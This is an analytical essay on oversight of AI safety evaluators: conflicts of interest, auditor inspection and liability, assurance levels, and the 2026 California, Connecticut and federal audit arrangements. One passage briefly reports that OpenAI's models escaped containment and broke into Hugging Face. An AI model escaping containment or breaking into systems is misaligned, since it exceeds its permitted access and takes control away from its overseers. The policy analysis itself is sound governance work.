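Disclosures and registers don't show whether an evaluator did its work properly. In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the board in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for these auditors, inspects samples of their work and can punish them.

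The evidence on PCAOB inspections is encouraging. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those whose governments did not allow it. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. More warnings could just mean more caution, but Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, also found a benefit to investors. Investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

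Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because some of its senior staff had used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. One source was a board employee who was looking for a job at KPMG.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. It could fine evaluators or revoke their accreditation, and it could pay more than a government agency to attract specialists. To protect it from capture, they would draw many of its board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Another evaluator could check an assessment by repeating it with equivalent access.

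Like Gujarat's back-checks, repeats would expose invented tests faster than leniency. Suppose an evaluator inflates every grade by one notch, and the random errors in its grades and the inspector's are independent, with a standard deviation of one notch each. The difference between their grades then has a variance of 2. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the number of repeats needed to detect the inflation is

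n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 ÷ 1² ≈ 16

An inspector that repeated three of the evaluator's assessments a year would need over five years to complete enough repeats. If both teams worked from the same evidence and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, about eight would be enough.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic assessment of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating three a year would cost about $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Inspection is probably the most promising of these safeguards against bias, but its record comes from a market with thousands of companies and a written standard for their accounts. An inspector has much less to check when a grade depends on judgement.

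### What liability did to credit ratings

Legislators could also make evaluators liable for inaccurate grades. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act increased the legal exposure of credit rating agencies and made it easier for the SEC to punish them. The threat might have made agencies more careful, but it might also have made them give lower ratings regardless of the evidence, because they are much more likely to be sued over a rating that is too high than one that is too low.

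*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and found signs of the second effect. After the Act, the odds that a bond had a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high, holding other factors constant. At those odds, a 30% share of speculative ratings would have risen to about 34%. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative rating on a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

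Investors also seemed to learn less from downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the Act to 0.65% after it, and the fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

The study is suggestive but not conclusive, because it compares a period that includes the financial crisis with the recovery. Defaults normally fall in a recovery, which raises the number of false warnings even if agencies change nothing. The measure is also harsh, since only about 3% of the companies that S&P rates B default in an average year. Agencies had already been tightening their standards for corporate ratings for decades before the Act.

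Dimitrov and colleagues partly answer these objections. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which they take as a sign that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there. In the quarter of industries where Fitch's share was smallest, the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high after the Act as before it. An economic recovery alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But the link between Fitch's market share and reputation comes from Becker and Milbourn, whose findings on competition Bae and colleagues later disputed.

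Raters' caution can harm the companies they rate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that after the Act, companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment relative to similar unrated companies.

One-sided liability could distort AI grades in the same way. Suppose an evaluator is deciding between a B and a C, and a grade that is too high would cost it nine times as much as one that is too low. It will give the C whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that the B is too high, even if it thinks the developer probably deserves the B. If developers could sue over low grades but victims couldn't sue over high ones, evaluators would instead lean toward grades that are too high.

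Brundage and colleagues also worry that evaluators, which have far less money than developers, would refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. They propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practices, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible. It seems sensible to hold evaluators liable for fraud or for skipping promised tests, but not whenever a well-graded developer has an accident, because evaluators would then probably protect themselves by giving many developers mediocre grades.

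### Keeping grades current

Evaluators can limit drift in their grading standard by having each new panel regrade old cases as anchors before it grades anything new. If each company's panel score contains an independent random error of about 0.1 points, regrading all eight evidence sheets from the Index's Winter 2025 edition would measure the change in standard to within about 0.1 points. This would detect a shift of a full notch (0.3 points), but not one as small as the 0.03-point fall that took OpenAI below a C+ in 2026.

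When an evaluator changes its rubric, it should publish one set of grades under both the old and new versions. Neither this nor regrading old evidence is expensive, but reviewers who regrade can't easily forget what a company did after that evidence was collected. A rubric's anchors, which describe what earns each grade, don't account for more capable models unless they describe the safeguards that a given level of capability requires.

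An expiry date addresses stale evidence, but fixed dates work badly when products change quickly. Suppose a developer makes an important change every two months on average, at unpredictable times. A grade that lasts six months would describe the current situation for only about a third of that time. Shortening it to one month would raise the share to nearly 80%, but would require twelve assessments a year.

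Brundage and colleagues prefer a schedule that depends on what is being evaluated. Evaluators would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major decisions after events such as a release or serious incident, and use software to monitor day-to-day behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the assumptions behind it, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change to any of these would suspend the certificate until the evaluator had reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already use versions of this rule, but AI systems change more often, and there is no consensus on which changes are material.

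Automatic withdrawal could benefit a developer with a D if it simply erased the grade, so the evaluator should keep the old grade visible, with the date and reason for its withdrawal. The evaluator also needs its own way to notice changes, because a developer with a B has little incentive to report a change that would cause the grade to be withdrawn. Software that detects changes in a model's behaviour from outside could help with public products, but not with models that a developer uses only internally.

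### Scope, uncertainty and track record

Kalkar and colleagues advise against grading a whole developer on safety. They want each finding to cover a particular version of a system in a particular use, because the same model may be harmless for drafting emails but risky for screening job applicants. Brundage and colleagues instead argue for assessing the whole company, because testing a well-protected public chatbot reveals little about a more dangerous model that only employees can use, or about how easily a thief could copy either model.

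A hospital shouldn't infer from a company's grade that a chatbot is safe for its patients, and a regulator shouldn't infer from tests of one chatbot that the company is careful. Evaluators should therefore state which decisions a grade is meant to inform. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly advises them to explain the aim of a test and the context to which its results apply.

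The stated scope should also distinguish failures from gaps in the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer can't avoid a bad finding by withholding information. That works only if readers treat the result as a warning. If buyers reject a D but accept "insufficient evidence", a developer expecting a D still does better by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues would have evaluators draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

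An uncertainty range would stop readers from making too much of small differences between grades. If a single evaluator's error has a standard deviation of one notch, a 95% range around a B runs from about C+ to A−. Averaging the grades of four independent evaluators would narrow it to between B− and B+. The range doesn't cover mistakes that all the evaluators share, such as believing the same false company report.

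Serious failures are too rare to give an evaluator a useful track record within a few years. It could build one faster by publishing probabilities for events that outsiders can check, such as whether a developer will release a safety report on the same day as its next model. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better. Twenty forecasts for each of nine developers would produce 180 results, possibly within a year. An evaluator could flatter its score by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write them. Even a good score on these questions would be only modest evidence that the evaluator can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

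### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A high level doesn't necessarily mean a good result, since an evaluator could be very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1, the evaluator spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It sends the model questions, including with the safety filters off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but it mostly relies on the company's own account of what happens internally.

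At AAL-2, the evaluator works for months and relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas the evaluator samples, but the evaluator could still miss a dangerous project that the company hid elsewhere.

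AAL-3 involves several years of continuous oversight. Evaluators can inspect the internal workings of every model, examine any decision and track how the company uses its computing power, which should reveal most undisclosed training runs. An oversight body can inspect the evaluators' work. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams, and is meant to detect deliberate deception by a skilled, well-funded company. Brundage and colleagues compare it to arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

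| Level | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible now | Relies on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Misses deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Unknown methods of evasion |

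Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible in January 2026. The projected dates for reaching them were uncertain and assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Graders who work from public documents, as the AI Safety Index mostly does, would not reach even AAL-1, because they lack the required access to systems and internal information.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That could give evaluators much of the access they need for AAL-2 and perhaps some of what AAL-3 requires. But AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the assessed company pay, so a developer-paid grade can't rise above AAL-2, however much access the developer allows. Kalkar and colleagues also report tensions over whether the embedded evaluators may publish their findings.

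The levels address the risk that readers will confuse a good result with a thorough investigation. They don't improve the investigation itself, and there is no evidence yet on whether two evaluators would assign the same level to the same work. A developer might also advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade, so a phrase like "moderate confidence in this finding" may be safer in public.

### Rewriting a B

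Suppose an evaluator has given an imaginary developer, Larkfield, a B. A version that carries its limits with it might read as follows.

| Part | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|
| Short form | B (plausibly C+ to A−), limited assurance, expires 31 March 2027. Not a finding that Larkfield is safe. |
| Meaning | Larkfield manages misuse risks better than seven of the eight other developers we graded. We have not estimated how likely serious harm is. |
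| Scope | The Larkfield 6 model, as released on 1 September 2026, and the company's decision to release it. |
| Not assessed | Models used only by Larkfield's staff, and other companies' products built on Larkfield 6. |
| Insufficient evidence | Protection against theft of the model. Larkfield declined to share its security records. |
| Assurance | AAL-1. We tested the model for five weeks and relied on company statements about its training. |
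| Payment | Larkfield chose us and paid $450,000, which was 6% of our income. We do no consulting for it. |
| Other commissions | Another evaluator gave Larkfield a C+. Larkfield cancelled a third assessment before it was finished. |
| Early withdrawal | A new flagship model, a weaker safety commitment or a serious incident. |
| Track record | Brier score of 0.17 on 140 forecasts about developers' conduct. Too few serious failures to test our grades. |

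The short form may be all that reaches a headline or a supplier spreadsheet, so it should contain the caveats whose loss would do the most damage. The evaluator's contract could forbid Larkfield from advertising the letter without the rest of the line, although it couldn't bind journalists. The evaluator should also write the public summary itself. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair, but the company could still put the bad news in the last paragraph of a fair summary.

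A purchasing policy could still demand a B and ignore everything else. A better policy would also specify the scope, the minimum assurance level and the maximum age of the evidence. This would give developers a reason to pay for deeper and more recent assessments, but a B that met all the conditions would still serve as permission to sell.

Nobody knows whether readers would understand the longer version. The evaluator could find out with the kind of survey experiment described earlier, comparing the bare B with the short form. If many people who saw the short form still thought an outside body had found Larkfield safe, the evaluator should publish its findings without the letter.

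## What the laws and contracts of 2026 provide

No law or contract required anyone to publish a grade like Larkfield's in 2026, but legislators, the White House and developers began to write down how outside evaluation should work. Five details matter most in deciding how far to trust the result: who picks the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator can see, who controls publication, and what a favourable result earns the developer. A dash in the table means that public accounts of the arrangement do not specify that detail.

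| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | What a favourable result earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer gets the report, and nobody has to publish it | Evidence that a court may consider |
| California panel's proposals (November 2026, not law) | Possibly the state | The developer | "Sufficient" access to models | Regulators get unredacted findings | Compliance with a state requirement |
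| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | The developer | – | – | Help in court, short of immunity |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | – | The evaluator reports to federal overseers | Compliance with a federal requirement |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | – | – | – | Nothing formal |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Unsettled | Nothing formal |
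| METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR, from its own funds | – | – | Nothing formal |
| OpenAI's planned contracts | OpenAI | – | – | OpenAI says it favours editorial independence | Nothing formal |

The developer picks the evaluator in every arrangement except the one California's panel proposed. The biggest gaps are in access and publication. According to CNBC, Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

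### California's register of auditors

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as IVOs. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but forbids it to accept payment that depends on the result.

This rule prohibits a bonus for a good grade, but an evaluator's main reason to be lenient is the prospect of winning next year's contract. An evaluator that charges $450,000 whether it gives a B or a D complies with the rule, even if it knows that the client will return only after a B.

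AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It probably doesn't include a test of a model's biology knowledge or a report card like the AI Safety Index, so unpaid graders could continue without registering.

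Under the text of AB 1405 that CalMatters publishes, a reasonable audit fee isn't a conflict of interest by itself. Registered auditors can't evaluate controls that they designed or operated. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. The rule is weaker for auditors who move to a developer. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bans job talks only while they are working on the audit, so they could ask the developer for a job as soon as they finish.

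Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence standards instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Those standards are well developed, but accountants have far more practice applying them to company finances than to AI models.

The public registry will list each auditor's certifications, procedures and the laws it audits against, but not its clients, so a developer could still hide the audits it disliked. The state is already building the registry, so adding an entry for each audit a developer commissions would be a fairly small change. It would probably do more to prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor than anything now in either law.

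Neither law requires the agency to inspect auditors' work routinely. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors can't punish employees who report them, and they must keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator would have something to examine. But a system that relies on complaints is badly suited to finding lenient audits, because the auditor and the developer are both happy with them and nobody else has to see the report.

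SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California, and the California State Senate press release on the signing describes the framework as voluntary. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore overstates what the state did. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bills. OpenAI also said it would prefer Congress to make independent technical assessments compulsory, which goes further than California did. Still, developers give up very little by supporting a law that doesn't require an audit.

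### What an audit is worth in court

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more. In March 2025, the bill gave them civil immunity for harm from a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. When Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, he was describing a version with a liability shield. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0 at the end of August.

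Under the enacted law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's guide on Mondaq (2026) describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. No audit seems to qualify yet, because the agency still has to identify the standards. It must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027.

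Suppose a victim sues a developer for $100 million and would have a 40% chance of winning if the developer had not been audited. The developer's expected loss is $40 million, so immunity would be worth that much. A presumption of reasonable care that cut the victim's chance to 25% would be worth $15 million. An audit that counted only as relevant evidence and cut the chance to 36% would be worth $4 million.

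The percentages are guesses, but a smaller legal benefit gives developers less reason to buy an uninformative audit. Such purchases were the danger in the earlier example of an agency that sold top ratings as licences. An audit could still be a bargain under the enacted version, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic assessment costs less than $1 million.

The law also gives the benefit to any developer that has had an audit, whatever the auditor found. That removes one reason to look for a lenient auditor, but the required contents of the audit report create another. Each report must list the deficiencies the auditor found and, where appropriate, measures to fix them. If a developer ignores a deficiency that later causes harm, the victim's lawyers will want to see the report. A cautious developer might fix the problem, as the legislators presumably hoped. It might also choose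 an auditor that defines the scope narrowly and words its criticisms gently, or forgo an audit.

### California's proposal to assign evaluators

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It brought forward the agency's deadlines, to May 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 2027 for the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also used the order to ask a panel of experts to consider tougher measures. These include stationing an IVO inside each frontier developer and independently verifying the safety documents that state law requires developers to file, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

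The state published the resulting recommendations in November. They would have California, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) adds that licensed IVOs would get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. A developer could then no longer hide a bad report from the regulator, although it might still hide it from customers.

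The most important suggestion for conflicts of interest comes from the panel described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel wants California to consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies would no longer hire their own. This departs significantly from the version of the IVO model that Gillian Hadfield, one of the panel's four members, proposed with Jack Clark in 2023, in which developers choose their own auditors.

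Under assignment, developers would apparently still pay the auditors, since the panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay them. That could work if the fee is fixed, as in Gujarat, but some of the old incentive would return if developers could bargain over the fee or veto auditors. The surcharge wouldn't make auditors more independent, because the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project.

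The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that developers report. This could eventually help test safety grades, because incident reports that all follow one official definition would be much better evidence than the current mix of lawsuits, press reports and voluntary disclosures.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

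### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut passed an AI law in spring 2026. Weil reports that it creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company in court but would not shield it completely from liability. A favourable result therefore appears to help a company more in Connecticut than in California, where the law gives weight only to whether an audit took place.

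The limit of five IVOs would give developers fewer evaluators to shop among and let the department get to know each one well. But if the nine companies in the AI Safety Index split evenly among five IVOs, each IVO would have about two of them as clients. An IVO with two equal clients and no other work gains from being lenient whenever its chance of being exposed is below 50%.

In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. According to Weil, developers would typically still choose and pay their IVOs. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the IVO provision.

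Compulsory audits would close a gap in California's system, which lets a developer with something to hide decline to be audited. But if a bad audit could bring trouble with a federal overseer, a developer would have more reason to look for a lenient IVO than it does when audits are optional.

The White House accord from September commits companies to much less. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and CNBC notes that it leaves the evaluators' funding, access and reporting unsettled. A company could keep its pledge to work with an outside evaluator by hiring a firm of its choice for one week and never publishing the report.

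European law isn't much stricter. The AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He thinks changing this would take legal mandates, including rules on how extensive an evaluation must be. Without such rules, an evaluator that wants two more weeks with a model has no leverage except refusing the work.

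### Who pays the evaluators inside the companies

In mid-September Anthropic announced the first partnership to embed outside evaluators in a frontier developer. Evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly and says the work is important and urgent enough to justify this. It thinks funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

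Anthropic's long-term answer is right, but the preference requires nothing of Anthropic until someone else is ready to collect the money. Anthropic could go part of the way without waiting for a government, for example by paying the same amount to an independent fund and letting the fund decide whether to keep Accenture. The evaluators would then have a reason to impress someone other than Anthropic.

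NPR found that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses as part of the companies' relationship. This may be a larger conflict of interest than Accenture's fee. NPR also found that the two companies' press releases on the embedded evaluators don't address the potential conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

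Suppose the evaluation contract is worth $5 million a year and Accenture earns $50 million from helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models. A harsh report would then put up to $55 million at risk. Some of that could disappear even if Anthropic never retaliated, because customers who read the report might decide not to adopt the models. A limit on the share of an evaluator's fees that comes from one client wouldn't prevent this conflict, since even $55 million would be a small part of Accenture's revenue. But a firm that large can also afford to lose Anthropic as a client.

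AB 1405 would address the problem more directly by barring auditors with any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. California would have to decide whether Accenture's work for Anthropic meets that description, though embedded testing may not count as a covered audit.

METR has tried to avoid the conflict by refusing payment. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to investigate how its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR says it accepted no payment for the work. It can afford to refuse. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

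Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate implies that $71 million would pay for about 120 to 240 basic assessments of a frontier developer. METR, the best-known evaluator, has far too few staff to carry out that many, so its shortage of people now looks more serious than its shortage of money. Smaller organisations may be in a very different position, and donors could lose interest.

METR refuses fees but still depends on developers in other ways. It has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with them because it works with their unreleased models and uses their AI products without paying for all the computing power. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relations with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. METR deserves credit for these admissions, which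 are evidence that the conflict of interest remains even when developers pay no fee.

Investors are another source of money. Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its investors will expect revenue eventually. If the revenue comes from businesses choosing between models, the company will have a reason to be accurate, but if it comes mainly from developers, the company will be tempted, like a rating agency, to favor those who pay it.

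OpenAI promised in October to announce the details of its contracts with outside assessors within weeks. It said the contracts build on its existing work with METR, Redwood Research and others. The assessors' independence depends most on whether OpenAI can end a contract early and whether the assessors may tell the public if it does.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators can read documents and run tests, but they often need an employee to tell them which documents matter. A dispute at OpenAI shows that the rules for these conversations can be unclear.

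In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. A company spokesperson said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was committed to embedding external assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

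The two accounts could both be true. An employee who gives an evaluator internal material could be breaking a data policy while trying to help with an assessment. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared and what OpenAI's agreements with the evaluators allowed.

But if Balesni is right about the mood among his former colleagues, evaluators may learn less even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who isn't sure what the policy allows will probably say nothing. A contract could list what staff may discuss with an evaluator and let them do so without a manager present. The company could still protect its most valuable secrets, such as the model's weights, and punish anyone who leaked them.

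Current law offers these employees only partial protection. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff who report the auditor, but it doesn't cover a developer's staff who talk to an auditor. SB 53, California's earlier law on frontier AI, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, but telling an evaluator that a test was rushed might not qualify. The November recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

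### The right to publish

An evaluator with perfect access is of little use to the public if the developer can stop it from publishing. The effect on grades is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer hires one unbiased evaluator, with the same typical error σ as in the shopping example, and blocks any grade lower than it deserves. The grades that do appear are too high on average by

√(2/π) × σ ≈ 0.80σ

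This gain is nearly as large as the 0.85σ a developer gets by commissioning three grades and publishing the best, but it requires paying only one evaluator.

The drawback of the veto is that half of the assessments produce no grade. Readers who know an assessment took place can treat the missing grade as a bad sign. Evaluators should therefore at least insist on the right to announce they have started work, even if they have to negotiate over the rest.

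The two leading developers publicly support the publication of evaluators' findings. A column in the Financial Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Publication is a harder question when a company believes that a finding is wrong or dangerous to reveal. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a report that explains exactly how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals.

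The column proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when the evaluator and the company disagree. The company could correct factual errors and add evidence. The public version would still state the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and whether the two sides had materially disagreed. This seems sensible, especially for grades, because a letter grade gives an attacker very little help. Security can justify withholding the evidence behind a grade but rarely the grade itself. An exception might be an F for protection against theft, which could be withheld until the developer had fixed the problem.

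California already has a similar rule for the annual report that each IVO must send the state on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. An IVO that redacts part of this report must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The same rule for audit reports would let developers protect real secrets while making it harder to hide an embarrassing conclusion.

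### Which safeguards the arrangements include

California's enacted laws are the most detailed of the new rules. The table compares them with the safeguards discussed earlier.

| Safeguard | Position under SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|
| Fee that doesn't depend on the result | Included |
| Ban on auditing one's own work | Included |
| Cooling-off period | 12 months for people leaving the developer, none for people joining it afterwards |
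| Statement of limits and missing evidence | Included, but only the developer has to receive it |
| Withdrawal of the evaluator's status | Included |
| Choice of evaluator by someone else | Absent; the November panel suggested considering it |
| Limit on income from one client | Absent |
| Public record of every commission | Absent |
| Routine back-checks | Absent; the agency can investigate complaints |
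| Expiry date for results | Absent |

California's safeguards mostly govern how an auditor behaves once it has the job. The state did not adopt safeguards that would affect which auditor gets the job or reveal that an auditor had been too generous. Gujarat's old system had a similar mix of safeguards, and many of its audit reports were still false.

Anthropic offers access that no law yet requires, and METR takes no fee from the developers it investigates. But neither arrangement lets an outsider choose the evaluator, and both depend on goodwill, since Anthropic could withdraw the access and METR's donors could stop giving.

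None of the arrangements produces a safety grade. A June 2026 version of SB 813 came closest. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it had two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's minimum legal requirements and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceed them. This would have created a simple grade of fail, pass or pass with distinction. The enacted law has no such scale. An audit report under AB 1405 must list results and deficiencies but needn't include an overall mark. Both laws require the state to publish a disclaimer that it isn't endorsing anyone.

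Readers may treat the audit itself as a mark of approval. The guide on Mondaq already advises investors to ask whether a company has had an AI audit, and to follow up if there is no audit record or if deficiencies remain unresolved. A busy investor might stop after the first question. A developer with a clean report and a developer with thirty unfixed deficiencies could both truthfully say that a registered auditor had audited them.
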